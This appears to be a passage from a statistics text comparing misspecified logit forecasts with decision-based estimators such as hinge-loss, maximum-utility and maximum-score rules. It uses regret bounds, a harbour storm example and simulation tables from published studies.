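Closing only after a fall is the best of the four and also does best under the hinge loss, but closing every day has the best log score. Under the decision maker's criterion, putting a reading on the wrong side of the cut-off loses |p − 0.5|, so a mistake at p = 0.9 is four times as bad as one at p = 0.6. Under the log score, it is about 18 times as bad. Avoiding mistakes on the fewer days with a probability of 0.9 therefore outweighs being wrong on the many steady days, whose probabilities are fairly close to 0.5.

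Kitagawa and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A calibrated loss ranks all decision rules correctly, for every distribution of the data, only if the penalty for misplacing a reading is proportional to |p − 0.5|. Among common losses, only the hinge loss has this property, and the logistic, exponential and squared losses do not. Kitagawa and colleagues extend the result to cases where one kind of error is worse than the other, and hence to other cut-offs, by weighting the two outcomes differently.

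The hinge loss loses this advantage when f must also be a straight line. In the harbour example, the line with the lowest hinge loss is flat at 1, so the harbour closes every day. A logit with a linear index is also flat and always forecasts 0.57. To recommend closing only after a fall, f should be −1, −1 and 1 at the three readings, and no straight line takes those values. Kitagawa and colleagues show this with a similar three-value example.

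They give two conditions that together restore the guarantee. First, the permitted functions must include the step from −1 to 1 that represents each permitted rule. Second, cutting any permitted function at a level other than zero must also produce a permitted rule. Non-decreasing functions satisfy both conditions, and linear programming can minimise the hinge loss over them. The guarantee still applies only to an exact minimum. In one of their examples, functions whose hinge loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum get every prediction wrong, while the best permitted rule gets half of them right.

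Kitagawa and colleagues tried the method on data from an American job-training experiment, using education and previous earnings to choose whom to train. In a held-out sample, their rule raised earnings net of costs by an estimated $626 per person over training nobody, compared with $67 for training everyone. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the experiment shows that the calculation is feasible but not that the rule is better.

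### Wrong nine times out of ten

Ben-David and colleagues use a very small example to show how badly a linear index can do. In one version, x is 0.1 or −0.1 in 90% of cases, and Y is 1 only when x is positive. In the other 10%, x is 1 or −1, and Y is 1 only when x is negative. Positive and negative values are equally common at each distance from zero. Acting when x is positive is wrong in 10% of cases, and no linear rule does better.

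By symmetry, the limiting intercept is zero. To find the sign of the slope, start from a slope of zero, where every forecast is 0.5. The derivative of the average log-likelihood is the average of (Y − 0.5)x, which is

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1) = −0.005.

The log-likelihood has a single peak, so the best slope is negative. It is about −0.18.

| x | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
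| Outcome Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limiting logit | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.454 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the logit is wrong in all the cases near zero, which make up 90% of the total. Each distant case has ten times as much influence on the slope as a case near zero, so the 10% of cases that are distant are just enough to reverse the slope's sign. If they were 9% of the total, the slope would be positive and the logit would be wrong only 9% of the time.

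Minimising the hinge loss also gives a negative slope here. Ben-David and colleagues show that minimising any convex loss can produce an error rate arbitrarily close to 100%, however rare the distant cases are, if the cases near zero are close enough to it.

The 90% figure depends on the cut-off being almost exactly 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.52, the logit model leads to action only at x = −1, and the decision is wrong in 45% of cases. The fisherman, with a cut-off of 0.25, would always stay ashore. He would lose 0.125 per unit of stakes on average, against 0.05 if he stayed ashore only when x was positive. An analyst would also have good reason to distrust this model, because its average log score is only 0.0005 better than a constant forecast of 0.5 and adding a cubic term would let it separate the outcomes perfectly.

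### Limits on the damage

The example needs most cases to lie very close to the boundary of the best rule. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider data with a margin. Scale the covariates so that every case is within distance 1 of the origin. Suppose that some linear rule puts all but a share ν of cases on the correct side of its boundary and at least a distance M from it. The linear rule with the lowest hinge loss then has an error rate of at most

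ν(1 + 1/M).

If M is 0.1 and ν is 1%, the limit is 11%. No convex loss can guarantee less than about half of this, or 5.5%. The limit is uninformative when the exceptions are common relative to the margin. For example, it exceeds 100% when M = 0.1 and ν = 10%, as in the reversed example.

Other losses can be more sensitive to a small margin. The worst-case error grows at least with the square of 1/M for the squared hinge loss, and exponentially for the exponential loss, until it reaches a fixed level. With M = 0.01 and ν = 0.1%, the error rate is at most 10.1% under the hinge loss, but can reach at least 12.5% under the exponential loss. For the logistic loss, Ben-David and colleagues derive a lower bound that grows roughly in proportion to 1/M, like the hinge loss's, so by this measure a logit is among the safer choices.

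Better-behaved covariates also reduce the harm. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) study linear rules with no intercept and covariates that spread out in every direction, without heavy tails or clumps at single points. Earlier work had shown that if the best such rule has an error rate of OPT, logistic regression's error rate is at most of the order of √OPT. Ji and colleagues construct a distribution for which it is that large. A small group of mislabelled cases tilts the fitted boundary by an angle of the order of √OPT, and the logit misclassifies the ordinary cases inside that angle.

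The density of their distribution jumps at sharp edges. If the density changes smoothly with direction, the error of the logistic fit falls to the order of OPT, apart from a logarithmic factor when the covariates are unbounded. Without smoothness, a second step after the logistic regression, using a form of hinge loss, achieves much the same error.

These results describe rates, and the constants matter. The proven lower bound is √OPT divided by about 188. When OPT is 1%, the bound is 0.05%, which is less than the best rule's error. The bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. So the theorem shows how the worst-case error scales as the best rule becomes nearly perfect, but it gives no reason to expect a logit to have a 10% error rate in ordinary data where a line could achieve 1%.

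### Maximum regret from plugging in wrong probabilities

Error rates count all mistakes equally, although a mistake at p = 0.51 does almost no harm when the cut-off is 0.5. Dominitz and Manski measure the harm by maximum regret, again using a covariate with four equally common values. If the model is correct, maximum regret with unlimited data is zero for every user who applies the right cut-off.

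The table gives their results for three wrong models and the correct one. "Varying cut-offs" means 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 at the four covariate values. "Any p(x)" covers all combinations of true probabilities in their study, and "rising" covers only those in which p(x) never decreases.

| Forecast | Cut-off 0.5, any p(x) | Cut-off 0.5, rising | Varying cut-offs, any p(x) | Varying cut-offs, rising |
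|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Logit | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Correct model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p(x) can follow any pattern, the logit has a higher maximum regret than a forecast that ignores the covariates. With varying cut-offs, its maximum regret is 0.23, which is worse than the 0.20 a user with no data could achieve by acting only where the cut-off is below 0.5. Knowing that p(x) rises reduces the logit's maximum regret in this case too, to 0.04.

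Dominitz and Manski fitted their logit by least squares, so the 0.31 figure doesn't apply to maximum likelihood. But a maximum-likelihood logit can also do badly in their setting. Suppose the chances of a storm at x = −3, −1, 1 and 3 are 0.67, 0, 1 and 0.33. The distant readings again make the slope slightly negative. A user with a cut-off of 0.5 then makes the wrong decision at −1 and 1, for an average regret of 0.25. Acting only when x is positive would reduce the average regret to 0.085.

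A model that matches the data exactly at some covariate values can still predict poorly at others. Dominitz and Manski consider a model with two parameters that reproduces the true probabilities at two values of x. If half the population has one of the other two values, and the probabilities there could be anything, the maximum regret at a cut-off of 0.5 is 0.25, whatever curve the model uses. For a user with a different cut-off, such as the fisherman, they find it safest to ignore the model at those other values, which for him means staying ashore.

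Adjusting the cut-off can also help here. When the true cut-off is 0.5, applying a cut-off of 0.6 to the logit's forecasts lowers the logit's maximum regret from 0.31 to 0.26. If p(x) is known to rise with x, adjusted cut-offs make even the overall frequency useful. Comparing that frequency with 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at the four values of x lowers its maximum regret from 0.25 to 0.08. These cut-offs make it harder to act where the risk is lowest and easier where it is highest.

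A small sample can reduce the logit's maximum regret. With a cut-off of 0.5, it was 0.25 with 40 observations, compared with 0.31 in the limit. When the limiting forecast is on the wrong side of the cut-off, chance variation sometimes moves the estimate to the right side. It has the opposite effect on the correct model, whose maximum regret rose from zero to 0.04. Dominitz and Manski averaged over 50 simulated samples for each combination of probabilities. The largest of many noisy averages tends to overstate the true maximum, so the logit's true figure with 40 observations may be even lower.

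## Choosing the rule that scores best on past data

A logit fitted by maximum likelihood can misplace the points where the predicted probability crosses the cutoff, because the fit does not depend on the user's payoffs. Elliott and Lieli's maximum-utility estimator instead searches a class of decision rules for the one that would have had the highest payoff on past data. With enough data, the chosen rule's payoff approaches the best that any rule in the class can achieve. But the estimator is harder to compute than a logit and more likely to fit noise, and when the logit is correctly specified, the estimator needs more data to do equally well.

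### Adding up past payoffs

The analyst first picks a function h(x, θ), such as a straight line or a cubic, with unknown weights θ. The rule is to act when h is positive. The stake, b(x), is the loss from a false alarm plus the loss from a miss. Both the stake and the cut-off, c(x), can vary with x.

Compared with not acting, acting in case i gains b(xᵢ)[1 − c(xᵢ)] if Yᵢ is 1 and loses b(xᵢ)c(xᵢ) if Yᵢ is 0. The estimator chooses the weights that maximise the average gain,

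(1/n) Σ b(xᵢ)[Yᵢ − c(xᵢ)] 1[h(xᵢ, θ) > 0].

Elliott and Lieli's own formula shifts and rescales this average, which doesn't change which rule wins.

Suppose the harbour has records for six days, on which the pressure fell by 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and storms followed the falls of 4 and 9. The fisherman wants a rule that keeps him ashore when the fall exceeds some threshold. Staying ashore gains him 300 euros on a stormy day and loses him 100 on a calm one. With a threshold of 2, he stays ashore on the last four days, avoids both storms and misses two calm days of fishing, so he gains 400 euros.

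| Stay ashore if the fall exceeds | Fisherman's gain | Correct decisions | Gain if some catches are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | −100 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| 7 | 300 | 5 | 300 |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The best threshold for the fisherman is 2, though any number between 2 and 4 would work equally well because no recorded fall lies between them. Someone for whom both errors are equally bad would choose 7, which gets five of the six days right. Manski's maximum score estimator also gives 7, because it uses a constant b(x), c(x) = 0.5 and a linear h.

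In the last column, costs vary with x. Suppose catches are better when the pressure is dropping fast, so that staying ashore on a calm day costs 200 euros after a fall of more than 4. On those days b is 500 and c is 0.4, and on other days they remain 400 and 0.25. The best threshold then moves from 2 to 7.

A logit fitted to the same six days has an index of about −2.85 + 0.42x. It gives a 24% chance of a storm after a fall of 4 and 32% after a fall of 5. With a cut-off of 0.25, the fisherman would sail into the first storm and stay ashore for the two calm days after it. He would gain 100 euros, the lowest gain for any threshold that keeps him ashore at least once. This comparison favours the maximum-utility rule because it tests that rule on the data used to choose it.

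### The payoff converges faster than the weights

Elliott and Lieli prove that the expected payoff of the chosen rule in new cases approaches the highest payoff available in the class, even if the class doesn't contain the best possible rule. A misspecified logit has no such guarantee. At a harbour where storms follow both rises and falls in pressure, a linear rule still can't capture both patterns, but this estimator will find the most valuable single cutoff.

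Their proof allows dependence between days if it fades quickly enough. It also requires a bounded set of weights and a function h that changes smoothly with them. Su shows that neither condition is necessary when the observations are independent and the class isn't too complex.

The theorem concerns payoffs, so it doesn't require the weights to converge. Several sets of weights may lead to the same decisions, as the thresholds from 2 up to 4 do in the six-day example. Elliott and Lieli think this does little harm in forecasting, because a user has no reason to prefer one set to another. The ambiguity would matter to an economist who wanted to interpret the weights.

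Under further conditions, mainly that the best set of decisions is unique and that no rule in the class predicts perfectly, the highest average payoff in the sample is approximately normally distributed around the best attainable payoff. The error shrinks like 1/√n, so users can attach a confidence interval to the payoff. For example, if the fisherman stays ashore on 300 of 1,000 independent days under the best-scoring rule, and storms come on 120 of those 300, his gain is 18 euros a day with a standard error of 3.5. The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 25 euros.

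The maximum-score weights converge more slowly. In 1990 Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved that the error in the weights shrinks like n^(−1/3) and that its limiting distribution isn't normal. According to *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* (2016), Kim and Pollard's conditions include an unobserved error term with a median of zero at every x and covariates with a smooth, bounded density.

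A rough calculation for one covariate explains both rates. If the estimated crossing point is off by δ, the share of days with a wrong decision is proportional to δ. The average regret on those days is also proportional to δ, because p(x) is close to the cut-off near the true crossing point. The overall regret is therefore proportional to δ². But the estimated and true crossing points lead to different decisions on only about nδ days in the sample, so chance moves the measured difference in payoff by an amount proportional to √(δ/n). We can't reliably detect the error until δ² exceeds √(δ/n), which requires δ to be larger than about n^(−1/3).

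Halving the error in the crossing point therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logit. The regret is proportional to δ², so it shrinks like n^(−2/3). This is faster than the 1/√n error in measuring the payoff, so the slow convergence of the weights doesn't invalidate the confidence interval.

They do make it hard to tell how precise the estimated crossing points are. The ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates the rule on samples drawn with replacement from the data, gives invalid intervals for the weights. Researchers have developed alternatives that use smaller subsamples or a modified bootstrap. Horowitz (1992) instead smoothed the criterion, which gave estimated weights that converge faster and have a normal limiting distribution. *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators* (2025) replaces the criterion's jump with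 a kink, and obtains a normal limit and a rate between n^(−1/3) and n^(−1/2) if the underlying functions are smooth enough. The convex criterion that Liu and colleagues studied reaches n^(−1/2), but only under the stronger conditions described earlier.

One can also estimate the best attainable payoff without limiting the rules to a fixed class. *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the class grow with the sample size. Infinitely many functions then have the right sign everywhere, so the paper uses a strictly convex loss, which excludes the hinge loss, to single out one of them. The estimated payoff is still approximately normal with an error of order 1/√n, provided cases near the boundary between the two decisions are rare enough.

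### Searching a step function

The average gain stays constant as the weights change, then jumps when a case crosses the boundary. Its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the usual software for maximising a likelihood, which uses the slope to choose each step, does not work here.

With one covariate and a single threshold, an analyst can try all n + 1 possibilities. The number grows quickly with more covariates. For 1,000 days, a straight line in two covariates can separate days of action from days of inaction in about a million ways. With ten covariates, there are more than 10²³ ways. Horowitz and Lee describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

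Elliott and Lieli use simulated annealing. The program makes random changes to the weights and keeps any that raise the payoff. Early on it also accepts many changes that lower the payoff, which helps it escape from a rule that beats similar rules but isn't the best overall. It accepts fewer of these changes as the search goes on. The method can handle a payoff that jumps as the weights change, but it provides no way to confirm that the final rule is the best.

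Mixed-integer programming can find the rule with the highest payoff on past data. It gives each past case a variable dᵢ, which is 1 if the rule acts and 0 if it doesn't, and adds inequalities that force dᵢ to agree with the sign of the index. The payoff is then Σ b(xᵢ)[Yᵢ − c(xᵢ)]dᵢ, a weighted sum of the dᵢ. The solver divides the possible solutions into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better rule than the best one found so far. If the analyst stops early, the solver can calculate how much higher the maximum could be than the best payoff found.

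The method has become much faster. In 2008 Florios and Skouras needed 10.5 hours to find exact maximum-score weights for 842 commuters and four parameters. Chen and Lee (2016), in *Best Subset Binary Prediction*, solved the same problem in under five minutes with a newer solver and a narrower range for the weights. When they allowed the rule to use at most five of nine optional covariates, they accepted an approximate solution with a preset margin of error, which took about ten minutes. Horowitz and Lee still know of few applications with many more than 1,000 observations.

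Horowitz and Lee's method, described earlier, avoids the search when the covariates take only a limited number of distinct values. The observed sign at each value gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. Two linear programs, which are easy to solve even when large, then find the lowest and highest index for a new case. If 10,000 days contain only 50 distinct sets of readings, the method has 50 sign restrictions, while the mixed-integer version has 10,000 yes-or-no variables. But the method assumes that some linear index has the right sign everywhere. The maximum-utility estimator finds the best linear rule without this assumption.

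### Limiting the overfitting

In the six-day example, a cubic can match every outcome and earn 600 euros, the most possible. The fisherman then stays ashore after a fall of 4 but goes out after falls of 5 and 7. Those two calm days may have been luck, in which case following the cubic would cost him money in future. A logit can also overfit, but Elliott and Lieli find the problem more severe for their own method.

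Su's remedy subtracts a penalty for complexity. The analyst lists classes of increasing flexibility, such as lines, quadratics and cubics, and finds the maximum-utility rule in each. The penalty for each class estimates how much that rule's payoff on past data overstates its payoff in new cases. The analyst then chooses the rule with the highest payoff after the penalty.

One of Su's penalties is valid for any distribution of the data. With one covariate and a polynomial of degree k, its main term in units of payoff is

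R √[2(k + 1) ln(en/(k + 1)) / n],

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs and e is the base of natural logarithms. For the fisherman, R is 300 euros. With 1,000 days, the penalty is 51 euros a day for a line and 69 for a cubic, so the cubic would have to earn 18 euros a day more than the line on past data. In the earlier example where he knew all the right crossing points, his errors cost him only 27.50 euros a day in total. A penalty this large would often reject a cubic that was worth having.

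Penalties estimated from the data should be more accurate. To compute one such penalty, the analyst splits the sample in half and searches the class for the rule whose average payoff on the first half most exceeds its average payoff on the second. Both halves come from the same process, so a large gap suggests that the class is flexible enough to fit noise. Other versions randomly swap days between the halves many times, or reweight the days as a bootstrap does. Each repetition requires another search over a step function, so the extra accuracy takes more computing time.

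Su proves that all these methods balance the penalty against the payoff lost by using too simple a class. If one of the classes contains the best possible rule, the expected regret falls to zero, at a rate of n^(−1/2) for the penalties estimated from the data. The penalty in Akaike's information criterion, a common way to choose between likelihood models, instead corrects the likelihood, so the criterion can favour a term that improves the fit far from any crossing point.

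Elliott and Lieli use a statistical test to choose between classes of rules. To compare a line with a cubic, they find the best linear rule on all the data and the best cubic rule on a random subsample, such as three quarters of the days. If they used all the days for both and the cubic terms didn't improve the decisions, the two rules would converge to the same decisions, and the difference in their payoffs would vary too little for the usual normal approximation. Leaving out some days for the cubic gives the difference enough variation for a test.

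Suppose storms come on a fifth of 1,000 independent days. At the 5% level, the test would select the cubic if it earned about 2.40 euros a day more than the line, after allowing for the smaller subsample, compared with 18 euros under the distribution-free penalty. But the test relies on a large-sample approximation, which doesn't account for the cubic's greater ability to fit noise. Su adds that a rule chosen after such a test has complicated statistical properties, and that Elliott and Lieli didn't work them out.

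The number of covariates also needs limiting. Chen and Lee search for the rule that makes the most correct predictions using at most a fixed number of optional covariates, and recommend choosing that number by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the rule on part of the data and checks it on the rest. If the rule uses s covariates out of p candidates, its expected accuracy falls short of the best such rule's by an amount of order

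√[s ln(max(p, n)) / n].

This quantity depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. With 1,000 observations, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises it by about 40%, as does doubling the number of covariates in the rule. Chen and Lee treat both kinds of error as equally bad, so a user with a different cut-off would need to weight them differently.

### Keeping the logit and moving the cut-off

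A simpler fix is to keep the logit's ranking of the cases and change only the cutoff probability above which the user acts. The analyst sorts past cases by their fitted probabilities, calculates the total payoff for each possible cutoff, and picks the best one. This is the maximum-utility estimator with one unknown, so it needs only n + 1 sums and has little room to fit noise. In the six-day example, the fisherman should stay ashore when the logit's probability exceeds a cutoff anywhere between about 0.12 and 0.23, instead of 0.25. This raises his gain on those days from 100 euros to 400.

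Retuning the cut-off can work perfectly if the fitted probability is higher in every case where the user should act than in every case where they shouldn't. A logit with the wrong link but the right relative weights meets this condition whenever p(x) rises with the index. In the symmetric four-reading example, the user with a cut-off of 0.80 only needed to lower it to 0.70.

If the ranking is wrong, retuning can correct only some of the wrong decisions. In the example with pressure and wind, the logit ranks some days with a 10% chance of a storm above others with a 90% chance. For a user with a cut-off of 0.5, a new level corrects the decisions for only one of these two groups of days, which reduces wrong decisions from 8% of days to 4%. In the example where the logit's slope has the wrong sign, retuning reduces the error rate from 90% to 45%, but a new linear rule would be wrong only 10%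 of the time.

Retuning suits one user at a time, but recalibration can help users with any cut-off because it replaces each fitted probability with the observed frequency of the event among cases with similar fitted probabilities. The recalibration curve needs to be more flexible than the logistic curve, or at least have a different shape. Refitting a logistic curve to the logit's own index on the same data would reproduce the original curve, because the original fit already chose the best slope and intercept.

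With unlimited data, recalibration gives the probability of the outcome given the logit forecast alone. This equals p(x), the true probability given all the predictors, only if all cases with the same forecast have the same true probability. But if p(x) is always within 0.05 of the recalibrated forecast, a user who relies on the forecast instead of p(x) loses at most 0.05 per unit of stakes on average, because regret per unit of stakes never exceeds the gap between the forecast and p(x).

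Moving the cut-off cannot always repair the logit's forecasts. In the earlier harbour example, storms follow sharp rises and sharp falls in pressure equally often, so the limiting logit is flat and gives every day the same forecast. Any cut-off then leads to either always sailing or never sailing.

### When it pays to estimate first

If the model is right, the usual two-step method makes better use of the data. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The covariate x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the average advantage of one action over the other is proportional to x, so the right decision changes at x = 0. The analyst knows the slope of this line but not its intercept, and the observed payoffs include normally distributed noise.

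The two-step method, which estimates the line by least squares and acts according to its sign, has an expected regret of exactly 1/(2n) when the noise has a variance of 1. Hu and colleagues simulated the alternative of choosing the crossing point with the best past payoff, 500 times at each of many sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Its regret fell roughly like n^(−2/3), matching the rough calculation above. Unlike the direct search, least squares can distinguish between crossing points that lie between the same two neighbouring observations, because even observations far from the crossing point help to locate the line.

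With 1,000 observations, the two-step method has a regret of 0.0005, while the direct search has a regret of about 0.005 by a standard large-sample approximation. But if the analyst's model were wrong and its crossing point converged to 0.1 instead of zero, the two-step method would have a regret of at least 0.005 however much data it had. The direct search would then do better beyond roughly 900 observations. With a few hundred, the wrong model would still give better decisions on average.

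Hu and colleagues prove that the two-step method's advantage holds more generally, with yes-or-no prediction as a special case. With a correct model and no other assumptions, both methods guarantee only that regret falls like n^(−1/2). Both do better when near-ties between the actions are rare, but the two-step method improves more. It also has the practical benefit, they note, of producing a risk estimate, which lets a person weigh other information before deciding in a way that a bare instruction to act does not. For simple models that are bound to be wrong, they find that direct fitting has the advantage.

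The two-step method can also work well without a logit or any other fixed formula for p(x). In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* (2005; final version 2007), Audibert and Tsybakov disproved the conjecture that applying a cut-off to estimated probabilities generally converges more slowly than searching directly for the rule with the fewest errors. Their margin condition limits how often p(x) comes close to 0.5. When such cases are rare, small errors in the estimated probability seldom change a decision, and regret can fall faster than 1/n.

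As Hu and colleagues explain, Audibert and Tsybakov proved that estimating p(x) first can be optimal, but not that the direct search is slower on the same problem, and their assumptions about the two methods aren't directly comparable. The result also doesn't apply to a misspecified logit, since it concerns estimates of p(x) that keep improving as the data grow.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for decisions that can vary continuously, such as how much stock to order. One method estimates the model by maximum likelihood and then optimises the decision, while another fits the model to the decision's costs. The paper proves that, with a correct model and enough data, the first method is at least as likely as the second to keep regret below any given level, because regret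 depends on the squared error in the parameters and maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples. When the model is wrong, the ranking reverses. The proofs assume that costs change smoothly with the decision, so they don't apply directly to a choice between acting and not acting.

Hardly any real model is exactly right, so whether that reversal applies in practice depends on how wrong the model is. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) measures this mainly by the extra loss, with unlimited data, from using the maximum-likelihood parameters instead of the best parameters for the decision. When this gap is large, fitting directly makes high regret less likely. When the model is nearly right, estimating first can still be better at avoiding very large regrets.

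The same measure is useful for yes-or-no decisions, even though the theorems don't cover them. In the symmetric four-reading example, the gap is 0.025 per unit of stakes for the user with a cut-off of 0.80 and zero for a user with a cut-off of 0.5. The logit's probabilities are equally wrong for both users, but only the first has a reason to replace it.

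## How much logit and probit lose in simulations and real data

A logit with the wrong index can lose most of what good decisions would have earned, while a wrong link function of an ordinary shape usually loses very little. The evidence is clearest in simulations, where researchers know the true probabilities, and less clear in real data. In a study of German loans, giving each loan its own cut-off raised a bank's profits about twice as much as replacing the logit did.

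### The right link with the wrong index

Elliott and Lieli's 2010 working paper compares logits with the maximum-utility estimator, which searches for the rule with the highest payoff on past data. In their first simulated population, x is equally likely to take any value between −2.5 and 2.5, and

p(x) = Λ(−0.5x + 0.2x³),

where Λ is the logistic curve. Both errors are equally bad, so the cut-off is 0.5. A logit whose index contains x, x² and x³ is a correct model of this population. A logit with only x in its index has the right link but the wrong index.

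The true probability is above 0.5 when x is between −1.58 and 0 or above 1.58. With unlimited data, the linear logit has a slope of 0.22 and crosses the cut-off only at zero. The slope is positive because p(x) rises steeply at both ends of the range, where x is furthest from zero and has the most influence on the fit. Following the logit therefore means acting whenever x is positive, which is wrong for every x between −1.58 and 1.58, or 63% of cases. Acting only when x is above 1.58, or whenever it is above −1.58, would be wrong in 32% of cases.

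Most of these mistakes reduce the payoff only slightly, because p(x) stays between 0.42 and 0.58 where the logit is wrong. Elliott and Lieli measure results by relative utility, which is a rule's payoff as a percentage of the payoff from knowing p(x). They count the payoff of never acting as zero. Knowing p(x) yields 0.047 per unit of stakes. The best single cut yields 0.031, a relative utility of 67%, and the limiting linear logit yields 0.016, a relative utility of 34%.

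Elliott and Lieli fitted each rule to 75 observations, tested it on 5,000 new ones and repeated this 500 times. The table compares the average results with the values for unlimited data. It also covers a second user, whose cut-off rises with x from 0.44 to 0.56. The kernel method estimates p(x) by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar values of x.

| Relative utility (%) | Cut-off 0.5, unlimited data | Cut-off 0.5, 75 observations | Rising cut-off, unlimited data | Rising cut-off, 75 observations |
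|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 34 | 37.0 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Linear maximum-utility rule | 67 | 50.3 | 50 | 31.9 |
| Cubic logit | 100 | 73.1 | 100 | 67.1 |
| Cubic maximum-utility rule | 100 | 67.1 | 100 | 61.3 |
| Kernel | 100 | 49.2 | 100 | 35.4 |

The linear maximum-utility rule scored 13 points higher than the linear logit when the cut-off was 0.5, and 20 points higher with the rising cut-off. The cubic logit scored 6 points higher than the cubic maximum-utility rule in both cases, because it was the correct model and made better use of the data.

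The rising cut-off makes the limiting linear logit almost worthless, because its rule is still to act whenever x is positive. Compared with never acting, this gains when x is above 1.73 and loses almost exactly as much when x is between 0 and 1.73. The share of correct predictions hardly shows the problem. On new data, the linear logit was right 53% of the time and the linear maximum-utility rule 54%, but the maximum-utility rule earned almost three times as much.

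The percentages depend heavily on which payoff counts as zero. If the fisherman, with his cut-off of 0.25, used the limiting linear logit in this population, he would always act, because its forecasts never fall below 0.37. That is right unless x is below −2.23, and his relative utility would be 99%. The restaurant owner, with a cut-off of 0.75, would never act, because the forecasts never rise above 0.63, and her relative utility would be 0%. Yet both would lose about 0.003 per unit of stakes compared with knowing p(x). The user with a cut-off of 0.5 loses 0.031, ten times as much. So the simulation shows how bad a linear logit can be for users with cut-offs near 0.5, not for users in general.

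An analyst with 75 observations would often miss the error, because a standard 5% test of the linear logit against the cubic one rejected the linear model in only about a third of samples. Elliott and Lieli also used tests to choose between the linear and cubic versions. With a cut-off of 0.5, choosing by the standard test earned 52.7% for logit and 57.3% for the maximum-utility rule. Their own test, which compares payoffs, rejected the linear rule in almost two thirds of samples and raised the maximum-utility figure to 61.5%. But a logit that always included the cubic terms earned 73.1%, so in this population adding the missing terms helped more than switching from maximum likelihood to maximum utility.

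The simulation also shows how badly a direct search can overfit. The cubic maximum-utility rule earned 226% of what knowing p(x) would have earned on the 75 observations used to fit it, but only 67% on new data. The cubic logit fell from 139% to 73%. Comparing the two on the fitted data would have favored the maximum-utility rule by a wide margin, even though the logit did better on new data.

### A curve that no logit can follow

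The second population uses the earlier example in which p(x) depends only on the sum of two covariates and crosses a cut-off of 0.75 three times. Each covariate is uniformly distributed between −3.5 and 3.5. As x₁ + x₂ increases, p(x) rises above the cut-off at about −1.5, falls below it at 0.6 and rises above it again at 2.7. The working paper's formula for this curve, quoted earlier, has a cubic coefficient of 0.4, which would give only one crossing. Su uses 0.04, which gives all three, so the 0.4 is probably a misprint.

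A logit with a linear index has the right relative weights in this population, but no increasing link could reproduce the curve. Adding cubic terms doesn't make the logit correct either. Elliott and Lieli used 500 observations for fitting and also considered a user whose stakes are three times as high when x₁ + x₂ is between −1.5 and 1.5.

| Relative utility on new data (%) | Equal stakes | Higher stakes in the middle |
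|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 59.8 | 30.2 |
| Cubic logit | 60.1 | 34.2 |
| Linear maximum-utility rule | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| Cubic maximum-utility rule | 81.4 | 71.9 |
| Kernel | 74.8 | 58.8 |

Adding quadratic and cubic terms to the logit hardly helped. It brought the fitted curve closer to p(x) overall, but not at the values of x where the decision should change. Adding the same terms to the maximum-utility rule raised its relative utility by 10 points or more.

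Raising the stakes in the middle of the range halved the logit's relative utility. The fitted logit is the same for both users, and it happens to make many mistakes in the middle, where mistakes reduce the second user's utility most. The maximum-utility estimator can accept more mistakes elsewhere to make fewer there, so its relative utility fell by less.

The kernel method beat the cubic logit by 15 points with equal stakes and by 25 points with unequal ones. Both methods estimate p(x) without using the payoffs, and the analyst applies the cut-off afterwards. Much of the logit's poor performance here therefore comes from its inflexible curve, and only part of the gap between it and the maximum-utility rule is evidence for fitting to payoffs. The cubic maximum-utility rule still did better than the kernel method, but it had the advantage of a form just flexible enough for three crossings.

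Overfitting was milder with 500 observations, but still worse for the direct search. On the fitting data with equal stakes, the cubic maximum-utility rule earned 135% and the cubic logit earned 77%.

### Results with more data

Su repeated both simulations with 500 and 1,000 observations. In the first population, low values of x were now somewhat more common than high ones. Su also uses a different payoff as the zero point, the average of the payoffs from always acting and never acting. The table gives relative utility on new data after fitting to 1,000 observations, with a cut-off of 0.5 in the first population. The penalised rule is a line, a quadratic or a cubic, chosen with the version of Su's penalty based on repeatedly swapping cases between two halves of the data.

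| Relative utility (%) | First population | Second, equal stakes | Second, higher stakes in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logit | 32 | 59 | 28 |
| Cubic logit | 97 | 60 | 32 |
| Linear maximum-utility rule | 55 | 70 | 53 |
| Cubic maximum-utility rule | 70 | 71 | 56 |
| Penalised maximum-utility rule | 73 | 72 | 60 |
| Support vector machine | 93 | 26 | 5 |

More data didn't help the misspecified models. When the sample grew from 500 to 1,000 observations, the linear logit's relative utility fell slightly in both populations, as expected of an estimate that converges to the wrong curve. Every maximum-utility rule improved with the larger sample.

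But the loss from giving up a correct logit was much larger than in the earlier simulation. Elliott and Lieli had called that loss small based on a 6-point gap with 75 observations. With 1,000 observations, the gap between the cubic logit and the cubic maximum-utility rule was 27 points.

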